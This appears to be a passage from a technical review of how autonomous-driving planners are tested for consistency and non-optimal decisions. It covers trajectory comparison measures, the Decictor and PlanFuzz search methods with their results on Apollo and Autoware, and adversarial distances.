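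The reference is also the human label, not the network's output on the original image. Suppose a network steers 5 degrees too far left on the original image and 5 degrees too far right on the blurred one. It passes, although its output changed by 10 degrees. A network with a constant error of 9 degrees fails, although blurring the image did not change its output.

A single steering angle is also a poor measure of the path, because the effect of an error depends on how long it lasts. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, driving at 10 metres per second, a steering error of 5.6 degrees moves the car sideways by about 2 centimetres in a tenth of a second and by nearly 7 metres in 2 seconds.

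Planners that output waypoints allow a comparison in metres. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the positions in two plans at the same moment, the usual choices are the mean and the maximum of the distances between them:

mean = (1/n) × Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

maximum = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

The mean distance between two paths can be small even when they are different manoeuvres. To pass a cone 0.3 metres wide, a car 2.1 metres wide must keep its centre at least 1.2 metres from the cone's centre. Two plans that pass the cone on opposite sides are therefore at least 2.4 metres apart as they pass it. If they differ by that amount at two of ten waypoints and agree at the rest, the mean is only 0.48 metres. A harmless drift of 0.6 metres within the lane, lasting for the whole plan, has a higher mean, 0.6 metres. The maximum distance ranks the two cases correctly, at 2.4 metres for the change of side and 0.6 metres for the drift.

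Both measures are sensitive to timing. If two cars follow the same path at 10 metres per second but one is 2 seconds late, they are 20 metres apart at every moment. Measuring from each waypoint to the nearest point on the other path removes the effect of the delay, and Cheng and colleagues use a distance of this kind to guide their search. None of these measures accounts for what lies between the two paths.

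### Shared cells on a map

For the consistency check itself, Cheng and colleagues compare which parts of the map the car visited. They point out that human drivers weave slightly, and that a path with some weaving can still be optimal. They divide the map into a grid with 2-metre cells and list the cells that contain at least one recorded position of the car. If C is the set of cells for the seed scenario and C′ the set for the changed one, the overlap is

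|C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

The overlap between two paths is the number of cells they share, divided by the number of cells that at least one of them visits. The two paths count as the same decision if their overlap is greater than 0.6. Cheng and colleagues chose 2-metre cells so that the check would detect when the whole vehicle leaves the original path.

The threshold allows long detours. Suppose the original path covers n cells and the new path covers equally many, of which k are different. The paths then share n − k cells and visit n + k in total:

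(n − k) / (n + k) > 0.6, which means k < n/4

A straight path of 200 metres covers 100 cells. If 24 of them are replaced, the overlap is 76/124, or about 0.61, and the path passes. If 25 are replaced, the overlap is exactly 0.6 and the path fails. The car can therefore drive 48 metres in the wrong lane and still pass.

On a 60-metre route, the limit is 7 cells, or 14 metres. A 30-metre detour round a cone therefore fails on this route but can pass on a longer one, although the planner made the same mistake. Comparing only the stretch of road near the changed objects would make the result depend less on route length.

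The overlap also depends on where the grid lies. If the car drives parallel to a grid line and 10 centimetres from it, a sideways shift of 20 centimetres can move every position into the next row of cells, which reduces the overlap from 1 to 0. But a shift of 1.8 metres that stays within one row leaves the overlap at 1. With a randomly placed grid, shifting a whole straight path sideways by 30 centimetres has a 15% chance of changing its row.

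Weaving can cause the same problem, although the grid is meant to allow for it. If the car weaves across a grid line and half of its cells change, the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Testers could repeat the comparison with the grid moved by half a cell and report a failure only if the overlap is low both times.

A set of cells does not record the order or duration of the visits, so the overlap ignores timing, as Definition 1 does. Speed matters only if positions are recorded too infrequently. At 10 metres per second, positions recorded more than 0.2 seconds apart would skip some cells.

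Cheng and colleagues list the choice of threshold as a threat to the validity of their results, and rely on the human review to reduce the risk. The share of cases that reviewers confirmed ranged from 19% to 100% across the six seed scenarios, with 72% for the right turn and 43% for the U-turn. The reviewers also rejected cases in which the car took a clearly different but still reasonable path, so these shares do not reflect only the errors of the overlap measure.

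### Paths on the same side of an obstacle

A topological comparison depends on the obstacles and needs no tolerance in metres. Two paths with the same start and end are homotopic if one can be bent continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. All paths that are homotopic to each other form a homotopy class. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) expresses the comparison as a function H(τ₁, τ₂, O), which is 1 if the trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ belong to the same class around the obstacles O, and 0 otherwise.

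This function could replace the consistency check in Definition 1, with O as the set of obstacles in the changed scenario. In one Decictor case, Apollo takes the adjacent lane instead of driving between two cones near a junction exit. At least one cone lies between the two paths, so they belong to different classes regardless of the route's length.

Testing the definition directly can take a lot of computation. On a flat map, angles offer a shortcut. Let θᵢ be the direction from the obstacle to the car at step i, and add up the changes:

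Δθ = Σ (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)

*Topology-Driven Trajectory Optimization for Modelling Controllable Interactions Within Multi-Vehicle Scenario* (2025) calls the total turn of the line from one object to another the winding angle. Suppose a car starts directly west of a cone and ends directly east of it. The line from the cone to the car turns 180 degrees clockwise if the car passes to the north, and 180 degrees anticlockwise if it passes to the south. Weaving adds small turns in both directions, which cancel out.

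Planned paths rarely share an end point, because they usually end wherever the car will be after a few seconds. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore extend the definition to trajectories that share only their start. They assign each trajectory one of three modes relative to every other road user: clockwise, anticlockwise, or roughly stationary if the angle stays below a threshold. A trajectory that passes between two cars is clockwise relative to one and anticlockwise relative to the other. They prove that trajectories with the same list of modes belong to the same extended class.

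The threshold brings back some sensitivity to small changes. With a 90-degree threshold, a few centimetres can change whether a plan that ends roughly level with a parked van is classified as stationary or clockwise. Whole driven paths avoid this problem because they end at the same destination.

The angle also works for moving road users if the tester uses the car's position relative to theirs. When a car crosses a pedestrian's route, the line between them turns one way if the car goes first and the other way if the pedestrian does. The car's path on the map can be identical in both cases, so a grid would not distinguish them. *Synchronous Maneuver Searching and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also accounts for motion by adding time to the map, so that merging into the gap behind one vehicle and into the gap ahead of another become separate classes.

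Homotopy alone does not match what drivers mean by a manoeuvre. On an empty two-lane road, all paths from start to destination are homotopic, including one that changes lanes four times. *Spatiotemporal Motion Planning with Combinatorial Reasoning for Autonomous Driving* (Esterle, Hart and colleagues, 2022) cites Söntges and Althoff's argument that the strict mathematical definition of homotopy does not group trajectories in a way that suits driving.

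Esterle and colleagues instead use "manoeuvre variants", which also account for the order in which the car passes other objects. For example, a car might overtake a cyclist before reaching a parked van, or wait and overtake after the van. Both trajectories could leave the cyclist and the van on the right, but they are different variants. When a pedestrian is crossing the road, the car can pass before, after, on the left or on the right. When a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the car can stay behind or pass on either side.

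A simpler rule would record whether the car is to the left or right of an object when the two are level. Chen and colleagues warn that this rule is ambiguous on curved roads and at junctions, where "level" and "sideways" have no clear meaning.

*Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which concerns ships, counts 2^M classes for M obstacles whose passing side matters, or 1,024 for ten obstacles. That many classes is a burden for a planner that solves a separate problem for each one, but a tester comparing two given paths needs only ten angles for each path.

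The main weakness of classes for safety testing is that they contain no information about distance. A path that clears a cone by 5 centimetres is in the same class as one that clears it by 1.5 metres.

### Comparing consequences

A tester can also ask whether the new path leads to a worse result. If J(τ) is the cost of a trajectory, for example a weighted sum of travel time, discomfort and risk, the comparison becomes

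J(τ′) − J(τ) ≤ β

This rule compares the costs of both trajectories in the changed scene, so the tester has to replay the old one there. Unlike Definition 1, it accepts a switch to an equally good route and takes timing into account. However, the result depends on the weights in the cost function, and the rule treats two opposite manoeuvres as the same decision if their costs are equal.

Some safety scores jump when a trajectory barely changes. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a collision from DeepAccident, a dataset of accident scenarios, and shifted the car's path sideways in 55 steps, from the original path to one 6 metres away. They recalculated several safety scores at each step. A score based on time to collision fell from 1.0 to 0.0 between two offsets 2 centimetres apart, near 2.15 metres, where the outlines of the two vehicles stopped overlapping.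 A score based on post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, changed mostly between offsets of 5.1 and 5.4 metres.

A robustness test based on the time-to-collision score would count those 2 centimetres as the largest possible change and a shift from 3 to 5 metres as no change. Some jump in the score is appropriate, because contact either happens or does not, but the score does not show when a path is close to that jump.

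Luo and colleagues propose a learned score, FutureRisk, which changed by at most 0.019 between neighbouring offsets. All its changes over the 6 metres add up to only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a collision and a wide miss get fairly similar scores. In another scene, a trajectory that hit a vehicle scored 0.962, while one that came within 3.4 metres of another vehicle without touching it scored 0.975. FutureRisk therefore cannot replace a collision check. The score also rises with the number of surrounding road users, so Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only in scenes with the same road users. A test that adds vehicles would have to score both the old and the new trajectory in the changed scene.

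Temporal logic provides a score with a more precise meaning. It is a formal language for rules about events over time, such as "always keep at least 1 metre from the van". Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replace the yes-or-no answer to such a rule with a number. Their starting point is the signed distance of a position x from the set S of positions that satisfy a condition:

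- If x is in S, it is the distance from x to the nearest position outside S.
- If x is not in S, it is minus the distance from x to S.

Logical words then become operations on these numbers. "And" takes the smaller value, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" the highest.

Suppose the rule is to stay at least 1 metre from a parked van and to pass the 30-metre mark within 8 seconds. One trajectory passes the van with 1.4 metres of clearance and is 5 metres beyond the mark after 8 seconds. Its margins are 0.4 and 5 metres, and its value is the smaller of the two, 0.4 metres. Another trajectory stops 3 metres behind the van and 12 metres short of the mark. Its margins are 2 and −12 metres, so its value is −12 metres.

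Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a trajectory has a positive value ε, every trajectory that stays less than ε away from it at every moment also satisfies the rule. In the example, any trajectory within 0.4 metres of the successful one passes the van safely and on time. They measure distance as the largest gap between positions at the same moment, so two trajectories that follow the same path are still some distance apart if one is delayed. Their method is for metric temporal logic, but signal temporal logic, a closely related language, has a similar measure.

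This measure cannot jump as the time-to-collision score did, because it combines distances only through minima and maxima. Moving every position by at most 2 centimetres therefore changes the value by at most 2 centimetres. However, only the worst moment determines the value of an "always" rule, so one close pass and ten equally close passes get the same value. The measure also doesn't distinguish passing on the left from passing on the right unless the rule mentions the side.

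The value measures how far the trajectory could move before it breaks the rule, whereas the adversarial distance measures change in the input. A clearance of 0.4 metres, for example, does not show how far another vehicle could move before the planner chose an unsafe trajectory.

### Reading a decision from a trajectory

Another approach turns each trajectory back into a label, so that equality becomes usable again. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, do this for driving models that state a decision in words and also output a trajectory. Their rule reads one of four decisions from a 3-second trajectory. Let v₀ be the current speed and v₁ the average speed over the last half second, and apply the first line that fits:

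1. STOP if v₁ is below 0.5 metres per second.
2. SLOW if v₁ is more than 1 metre per second below v₀.
3. ACCEL if v₁ is more than 1 metre per second above v₀.
4. KEEP otherwise.

They used the rule to measure how often a model's stated decision differs from the one its trajectory expresses. For an earlier model, MindDrive, the two differed on 83.5% of frames. For Commit2Drive, which they trained to follow its stated decisions, the figure was 1.8%. The Commit2Drive figure comes from ten routes and the MindDrive figure from 219, but on the same ten routes MindDrive's figure was still 80.1%.

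Part of MindDrive's gap may come from translating between the two sets of labels. Zhang and colleagues count commands such as "maintain moderate speed" as KEEP. On 15,360 of 24,317 frames, MindDrive output a command of this type while its planned trajectory accelerated, which could be sensible if the command means reaching a moderate speed first. But a second test shows that the mismatch is real. When Zhang and colleagues forced MindDrive to use a particular command, the trajectory matched it on only 27% to 30% of frames, compared with at least 99% for Commit2Drive.

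The stated decision is a poor stand-in for the trajectory in a robustness test. On recorded scenes where MindDrive's stated decision conflicted with its trajectory, the statement was wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory in 13%, judged by what the expert driver did. A tester who compared only the statements before and after the input changes could miss a change in the trajectory or report one that never happened.

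Hard boundaries between labels cause the same problem as grid lines. A car at 8 metres per second that plans to reach 8.9 is in KEEP, and one that plans to reach 9.1 is in ACCEL. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the signed distance from a trajectory to the boundary of a decision, which is 0.1 metres per second in both examples. They use it in training to push trajectories at least 0.3 metres per second inside the intended decision. A tester could use it to set aside label changes close to a boundary. The time window also matters. Commit2Drive's gap was 1.8% over the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, but zero over the full 3 seconds.

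Raw rates of disagreement can also look better than they are when one decision is very common. Suppose a model states "don't yield" on 90% of frames and its trajectory doesn't yield on 90% of frames, with no connection between the two. They will disagree on only 18% of frames. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed rate by the rate expected from two unconnected outputs:

corrected gap = observed gap / (1 − Σ p(k) × q(k))

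Here p(k) and q(k) are the shares of frames on which the statement and the trajectory express decision k. A result of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means no more agreement than chance. The model ORION had an observed gap of 23.8% on whether to yield, but a corrected gap of 0.97. The same correction would be useful in robustness tests, because a planner that nearly always keeps its speed will appear very consistent without it.

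A stated decision can match the trajectory in the same plan and still differ from what the car does. Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from what the car then did on 52.4% of frames, because the model replans at every step and later plans can replace the decision. The four labels also describe only speed, so the label stays the same if the car passes an obstacle on the other side at the same speed. Zhang and colleagues note that the method would work for any decision that a fixed rule can extract from a trajectory, so a tester could add the passing side or the lane.

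### Choosing a comparison

The comparisons can give different answers even for a simple drive. Suppose a car travels 200 metres along the right lane of a two-lane, one-way road at 10 metres per second. Its side passes 0.55 metres from a cone on the line between the lanes. The temporal-logic rule requires the car to stay at least 0.5 metres from the cone and pass the 200-metre mark within 21 seconds. The table compares four altered drives with the original, ignoring the few extra cells and centimetres that a lane change adds.

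| Altered drive | Maximum distance (limit 1 m) | Cell overlap (must exceed 0.6) | Homotopy class | Temporal-logic rule | Speed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m closer to the cone throughout | Same (0.3 m) | Depends on the grid (1 or 0) | Same | Broken (−0.25 m) | Same |
| A stop that costs 2 seconds | Different (20 m) | Same (1) | Same | Broken (−10 m) | Different |
| 40 m in the left lane, round the cone | Different (3.5 m) | Same (0.67) | Different | Kept (0.05 m) | Same |
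| 80 m in the left lane, after the cone | Different (3.5 m) | Different (0.43) | Same | Kept (0.05 m) | Same |

The maximum distance is the most suitable measure for sensor noise and a single plan, because the best path stays the same and the result is in metres.

A tester looking for needless detours needs to compare both the homotopy class and the sequence of lanes, because each detects detours that the other can miss. Cell overlap is easier to compute and can serve as a first filter if people review the results. When several routes are equally good, the difference in cost is a fairer measure than any of these, if the tester can justify the weights.

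Safety tests need the signed distance to breaking a rule, which shows whether the car broke it and by how much. For models that output explanations in words, testers should read the decision from the trajectory and correct the agreement rate for chance.

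## Searching for scenes where the decision changes

After deciding which changes count and how to compare two paths, a tester still has to find a change that breaks the rule. Gradients are little help, partly because a cone is either present or absent. Apollo's planning module also uses many fixed thresholds, so its output often stays constant while the scene changes and then jumps.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Apollo 7.0 plans a change between two lanes 3.5 metres wide only if their centres are at most 3.8 metres apart. In one test the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo ruled out the change and the car never reached its destination. Moving the lanes one centimetre closer would not have changed the output, so the gradient at that point is zero and does not show that 8 centimetres would be enough. A search needs no gradient, only a way to run a scenario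 and a score that ranks the results.

### Decictor's loop

Decictor uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a small population of scenarios and keeps the most promising:

1. Fill the population with four copies of the seed scenario.
2. Make one non-invasive change to each, by adding, removing or replacing a participant.
3. Run the new scenarios in the simulator.
4. Task check: drop any scenario in which the car crashes or fails to arrive.
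5. Consistency check: compare the driven path with the one in the seed scenario. If they differ too much, record a non-optimal decision scenario.
6. Pool the old population with the new scenarios that passed both checks, keep the four with the highest scores, and return to step 2 until time runs out.

Decictor does not return recorded failures to the population, so it always builds new scenarios from ones in which the car still takes the right path, though perhaps less steadily than before. However, the parent of a failure can stay in the population and may produce a very similar failure in the next round, so the number of failures may exceed the number of distinct faults.

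The score is the sum of two parts:

D = f_path + f_behaviour

f_path = (1/n) × Σ minₚ ‖pᵢ − p‖

f_path is the average distance from each of the n points pᵢ on the new path to the nearest point p on the original path. If the car runs 0.4 metres to the side of its original path for a quarter of the route and matches it elsewhere, f_path is 0.1 metres, even if every position stays in its original map cell.

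The other part, f_behaviour, compares the car's heading, speed and acceleration in the two runs. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much the distributions of two sets of samples differ. A car that brakes beside a new cone but stays on its path has an f_path of zero and a positive f_behaviour. Cheng and colleagues included f_behaviour because a small change in heading or acceleration can come before a change of path. The formula gives the two parts equal weight, although only f_path is in metres.

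### Results on Apollo

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in its own simulator, SimControl, with six seed scenarios. They gave each method four hours per seed scenario and repeated every run ten times. They compared Decictor with two random methods and seven tools built to find safety violations. Because those tools do not look for needless detours, the researchers applied Decictor's consistency check to the scenarios they generated.

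The table gives the average number of non-optimal decision scenarios per run and, in brackets, the number that all the co-authors confirmed. BehAVExplor found more of these scenarios than any of the other six safety tools.

| Seed scenario | Decictor | Random non-invasive changes | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 9.4 (3.9) | 3.0 (1.4) | 2.5 (1.7) |
| Right turn | 11.9 (8.6) | 5.1 (4.6) | 1.6 (0.7) |
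| Lane following | 9.0 (9.0) | 4.4 (4.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| U-turn | 15.7 (6.7) | 7.2 (2.0) | 6.3 (2.3) |
| Crossing a junction | 12.1 (9.4) | 10.5 (8.1) | 3.8 (3.3) |
| "Existing driving road" | 5.8 (1.1) | 5.2 (0.4) | 3.0 (0.4) |
| Total | 63.9 (38.7) | 35.4 (20.9) | 17.2 (8.4) |

Both the constraint on changes and the score contribute to Decictor's lead. Random changes with neither produced 16.7 failures in total. The score alone raised the total to 25.8, the constraint alone to 35.4, and the two together to 63.9. The constraint probably helps because unconstrained changes more often block the car, and a blocked car fails the task check.

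Searching for crashes was little help in finding detours. BehAVExplor's total was only slightly higher than that of unconstrained random changes, and after the review the random changes had more confirmed failures (9.5) than any of the seven safety tools.

Other variants kept the constraint and changed only the score. Selecting scenarios by f_path alone gave 48.2 failures, and selecting by f_behaviour alone gave 48.6. Selecting by the overlap of map cells, the same measure that the consistency check uses, gave 35.0, no better than selecting at random. In lane following it was worse than random, with 1.2 failures compared with 4.4. Cell overlap is too coarse to guide the search because it often stays the same until the car has left its path.

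### The unconfirmed 39%

The 25.2 scenarios that the reviewers did not unanimously confirm still violate Definition 1, so a violation alone doesn't prove that a planner made a poor decision. Comparing the costs of the two paths would at least rule out switches between equally good paths.

Excluding these doubtful cases barely changes the comparison between methods. Reviewers confirmed 61% of Decictor's scenarios and 59% of those from random non-invasive changes, so Decictor's lead only rose from a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 after the review.

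### Six causes

Cheng and colleagues sorted Decictor's failures by hand into six probable causes:

| Probable cause | Share | Other methods that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a moving vehicle as stationary | 6% | None |
| Exaggerating the area that obstacles on the lane boundary affect | 29% | Random |
| Misjudging the space between two parallel obstacles | 28% | Random |
| Giving too much weight to an unrelated vehicle's movements | 15% | None |
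| Keeping too far from surrounding static obstacles | 10% | Random |
| Excessive caution about vehicles behind | 12% | Random and safety tools |

Three of these causes involve static obstacles and account for 67% of the failures, so uncertainty about how other vehicles will move could justify at most a third of the failures.

In one case from the second group, the car was due to leave a junction in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Decictor placed two obstacles near the exit, outside the path of the 2.1-metre-wide car. Apollo treated the lane as impassable and took the one beside it. Replaying the original path with the obstacles in place confirmed that the car could have driven through. Cheng and colleagues point out that the detour would raise the risk in real traffic, although it violated no safety check in the test.

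### Cost and limits of the experiment

Decictor took an average of 77.6 seconds per scenario, of which 67.2 went to simulation, 8.0 to constructing the change, 1.6 to the checks and 0.7 to the score. At that rate, a four-hour run covers about 186 scenarios, and six runs, one per seed, cover about 1,110. The 63.9 failures are therefore about 5.7% of the scenarios. The confirmed failures are about 3.5%, or one for every 37 minutes of searching.

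These percentages measure how often the search finds a failure, not how often Apollo would take a needless detour on the road. Random non-invasive changes led to failures in about 3.0% of scenarios, which is closer to a failure rate for arbitrary harmless changes, though it still depends on how the program places cones and vehicles.

The experiment covers one driving system, one map and six driving tasks. The reviewers were the co-authors, who knew what the method was meant to find. Cheng and colleagues also moved several of the safety tools from other simulators to SimControl, which could have affected the tools' performance, though the changes were mostly to the interfaces.

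Apollo does not always drive the same way in the same scenario. Ten repeats make the average totals more reliable but do not show whether a flagged scenario would fail again. A tester could check this by running the seed and the changed scenario several times each and seeing whether the paths differ more between the two scenarios than within each.

### Planning invariants

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) had earlier examined the same question for discrete decisions. Its tool, PlanFuzz, searches for harmless objects that make a planner stop or give up a necessary manoeuvre. The paper presents this as a security problem because anyone can leave cardboard boxes beside a road.

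Their rule for recognising a failure is a planning invariant. It consists of a driving situation, constraints on the surrounding objects, and a decision that the planner should keep whenever the constraints hold. For lane following, the constraints and the decision are roughly:

every static object is outside the lane, and no vehicle or pedestrian is about to enter it ⇒ the car does not stop

The constraints come from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, rather than from one recorded drive, so the invariant applies to every lane-following scene. Definition 1 covers only a single seed scenario. The invariant also needs no threshold for comparing paths, because the planner either executes the line of code that triggers a stop or doesn't.

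A yes-or-no result gives a search little guidance, so PlanFuzz looks inside the program. Apollo 5.0, for example, decides whether a lane is blocked by adding a buffer of 0.4 metres to each static obstacle and comparing the remaining width with the car's width, 2.11 metres. Suppose the lane is 2.7 metres wide, one box touches its left edge from outside, and another stands a distance d beyond its right edge. If d is at most 0.4 metres, the remaining width is

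2.7 − 0.4 − (0.4 − d) = 1.9 + d

The car drives on at both d = 0.4, where the width is 2.3 metres, and d = 0.3, where it is 2.2 metres, but the margin shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09 metres. Below d = 0.21, Apollo classifies an empty lane as blocked. PlanFuzz measures such margins while the code runs and adds a measure of how many program branches separate the current run from the stop command. A genetic algorithm then favours the objects with the smallest total. If an altered object breaks a constraint, PlanFuzz moves the object to the nearest position that satisfies the constraint.

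This rule does not fully explain the detour at the junction exit. If the two obstacles there left 0.5 metres on each side of the car, the remaining width would be 2.3 metres and the lane would count as open. Apollo 7.0 must have used a larger buffer or made the decision elsewhere in its code.

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, another open-source driving system, using 40 recorded drives in eight driving situations. PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. Only one appeared to be a programming bug. The others came from overcautious settings or rules:

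- A car following closely behind Apollo, without any sign of changing lanes, could make it give up its own lane change.
- Two parked bicycles near a junction with stop signs kept Apollo waiting for them to go first.
- Two boxes beside a single-lane road stopped Autoware. In the simulator, it was still standing there after about 30 minutes.

The researchers also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a bin and gave the recorded sensor data to Autoware. Autoware's decision was to stop on every frame.

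PlanFuzz is much faster than Decictor because it tests single decisions on recorded input instead of simulating the whole drive. From starting points known to lead to the nine vulnerabilities, it found each one in 46 seconds on average, less time than Decictor takes to run one scenario. However, it needs the source code, and someone has to mark the lines that signal a failure, which took an experienced author less than an hour.

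Replacing PlanFuzz's guided search with random sampling raised the average time to find a vulnerability to 208 seconds, and not enforcing the constraints raised it to 165. One of the nine vulnerabilities accounts for much of the 208-second average. For the other eight, the averages are 32 seconds for PlanFuzz, 74 with random sampling and 151 without enforcing the constraints, so the constraints mattered more than the guidance. A general-purpose testing tool with neither guidance nor constraints found none of the nine in 24 hours.

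A manual check found no false alarms, compared with 39% for Decictor, partly because the invariants define in advance what counts as wrong. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide would pass boxes standing 5 centimetres outside the lane with about 0.35 metres to spare on each side. Cheng and colleagues treat 0.5 metres as a safe distance, so stopping there may be defensible. Autoware is a clearer case of needless stopping, because its 1.2-metre buffer can make it stop even on a road 4.35 metres wide, where the same car would have more than a metre free on each side. Wan and colleagues warn that just shrinking the buffers could make the car less safe, and suggest margins that depend on speed.

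### Relations with a cost

Decictor needs a person to confirm the best path in each seed scenario. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, published in December 2025, avoids this by comparing the costs of two plans. It tests planners that guide a simulated robot through a house to find an object. If θ is the original plan and θ′ the plan after a change that should not make the task easier, the requirement is

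C(θ′) ≥ C(θ)

where C counts the steps. The study uses four such changes:

- Position: the robot heads for a different object first. Planners violated the requirement in 33.6% of tests on average.
- Action: a different action replaces one in the middle of the plan (20.3%).
- Condition: the robot has to manage with a narrower field of view (36.9%).
- Scene: the lighting or the materials of objects change, but the layout does not (37.0%).

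The average over the four relations and four planners was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. In one test, a robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it had to visit an intermediate goal first.

A violation is stronger evidence than a flagged scenario in Decictor, because the robot took a shorter route in the second run. But it does not prove that the robot decided badly. The robot does not know in advance where the object is, so even a sensible search can start in the wrong room.

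The rates also reflect inconsistency. If the number of steps varied at random from run to run, the second run would be shorter about half the time. The 37.0% for changes of lighting and materials may therefore mainly show that irrelevant details alter the robot's route. The highest single result was 67.2%, for one planner on short tasks. In that case the detour seems to have helped, probably because the robot saw more of the house early.

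### Tests of other driving systems

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Its method, CoCoMagic, evolves two populations together, one of starting scenarios and one of changes to them, such as a new pedestrian or different weather. Decictor searches only for changes. Varying the starting scenarios too reduces CoCoMagic's dependence on a few hand-picked ones, but nobody can then confirm the best path in each scenario.

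CoCoMagic instead checks relations between the two runs, which need not require the same behaviour in both. For example, the car should slow down when visibility falls. The search looks for cases where two versions of the system violate a relation to different degrees, which can show whether an update made the system less consistent. In the experiments, it found more distinct and severe differences than the simpler searches tested alongside it.

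*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) uses two kinds of metamorphic relation to test robots that follow spoken or written instructions. "Trajectory consistency" requires the trajectory to stay nearly unchanged when an irrelevant object is added away from the planned path. "Trajectory variation" requires the trajectory to adapt when, for example, the target object moves. Driving tests could use both, since Definition 1 covers only consistency and a planner that ignored every added object would pass it.

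*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turned 33 accident reports into scenarios for Autoware and expanded each into a tree, in which each child scenario adds one element to its parent. Comparing parent and child shows which element changed the car's behaviour. The 1,832 scenarios produced 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 185 failures to start. In 91.5% of the failures to start, an additional road user was in front of or behind the car. The method does not require that the original drive remain possible after a road user is added, so standing still may sometimes have been correct.

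Kim and colleagues searched Apollo 7.0, the version that Decictor tested, for collisions, unjustified standstills and failed missions. They found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes. Their checks don't use a reference path, so a needless lane change that still ends at the destination would pass.

### When a search finds nothing

The lane-following results show that an empty search is weak evidence that a planner makes no non-optimal decisions. Each of the seven safety tools searched that scenario for ten runs of four hours, 280 hours in all, and found none, while Decictor found nine per run. Cheng and colleagues say this is mainly because the safety tools do not take into account static obstacles, which caused the failures, so longer searches would not have helped.

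Decictor's totals were still rising when its time ran out, so they are incomplete. Wan and colleagues state that PlanFuzz cannot guarantee that a planner has no further vulnerabilities. Its algorithm may get stuck or stop too early, and some failures may need a road layout that is missing from the recorded drives. After more than 20,000 tests, Kim and colleagues had covered 63% of the outcomes of the decision points in Apollo's planning code, so their tests could not reveal faults in the code they never ran.

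If purely random testing runs n independent scenarios from a fixed distribution and finds no failure, the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 186 scenarios of a four-hour run, this bound is 1.6%. The bound does not apply to a guided search, because each scenario depends on earlier ones. It also does not rule out rare failures, whereas robustness under Definition 1 requires that there be none.

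## The smallest change that alters or breaks a plan

When a search finds a failure, a smaller change might also have caused it. A classifier has one adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. A planner has at least two, one for the smallest change that leads it to a different decision and one for the smallest change that leads it to a plan that hits something.

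### A different decision and a collision

Let x be the planner's input and x′ a changed input. The two distances are

Δ_decision(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, where the plan for x′ expresses a different decision

Δ_collision(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, where the plan for x′ leads to a collision

The smallest input change that alters a planner's decision can be larger or smaller than the smallest one that causes a collision. Suppose a car has to pass a parked van through a gap 1.5 metres wider than the car. The planner keeps a clearance of c metres from the van's perceived position and stops if there isn't enough room. The only input change is a sideways error in that position. If the van seems closer, the planner shifts its path away from it, and stops once the error exceeds 1.5 − c metres. If the van seems further away, the planner shifts its path towards the real van, and the car touches it when the error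 reaches c metres. The error that causes a stop is therefore the smaller of the two when c is more than 0.75 metres, and the larger when c is less.

A planner that keeps 1.0 metre of clearance has a decision distance of 0.5 metres and a collision distance of 1.0 metre. A planner that keeps 0.3 metres has a decision distance of 1.2 metres and a collision distance of 0.3 metres. A tester who looked only for changed decisions would rate the second planner as more than twice as robust, although a much smaller error makes it crash.

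*ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, uses the original plan only to diagnose how the behaviour changed. It judges safety by the clearance between the new plan and a hazard region. Among plans that keep enough clearance, a further score is highest when the clearance is exactly the required minimum, so swerves that are larger than necessary score lower.

A change in other road users' behaviour can cause a collision even if the plan stays the same. In one example from *CounterScene* (2026), a vehicle on another path originally stays on course and leaves the car enough room, but a slight, physically plausible change in that vehicle's steering leads to a head-on crash. A small collision distance of this kind may reflect the scene more than the planner.

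### Pixels, metres and seconds

Researchers usually measure changes to camera images with the L∞ norm. A budget of 8/255 lets each brightness value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. This budget does not correspond to a particular amount of rain or dirt on the lens.

Metres and metres per second are easier to interpret. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) simulates road users who misbehave and defines the counterfactual safety margin as the smallest departure from normal behaviour that could cause a collision.

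For example, suppose a car turning across a junction needs 3 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle 45 metres away, travelling at 12 metres per second, arrives after 3.75 seconds. If the car keeps to its plan, the two would meet if the other vehicle travelled at 15 metres per second or started 36 metres away. The margin is therefore 3 metres per second in speed or 9 metres in distance. Combining the two into one number requires judging how many metres of error are as serious as one metre per second.

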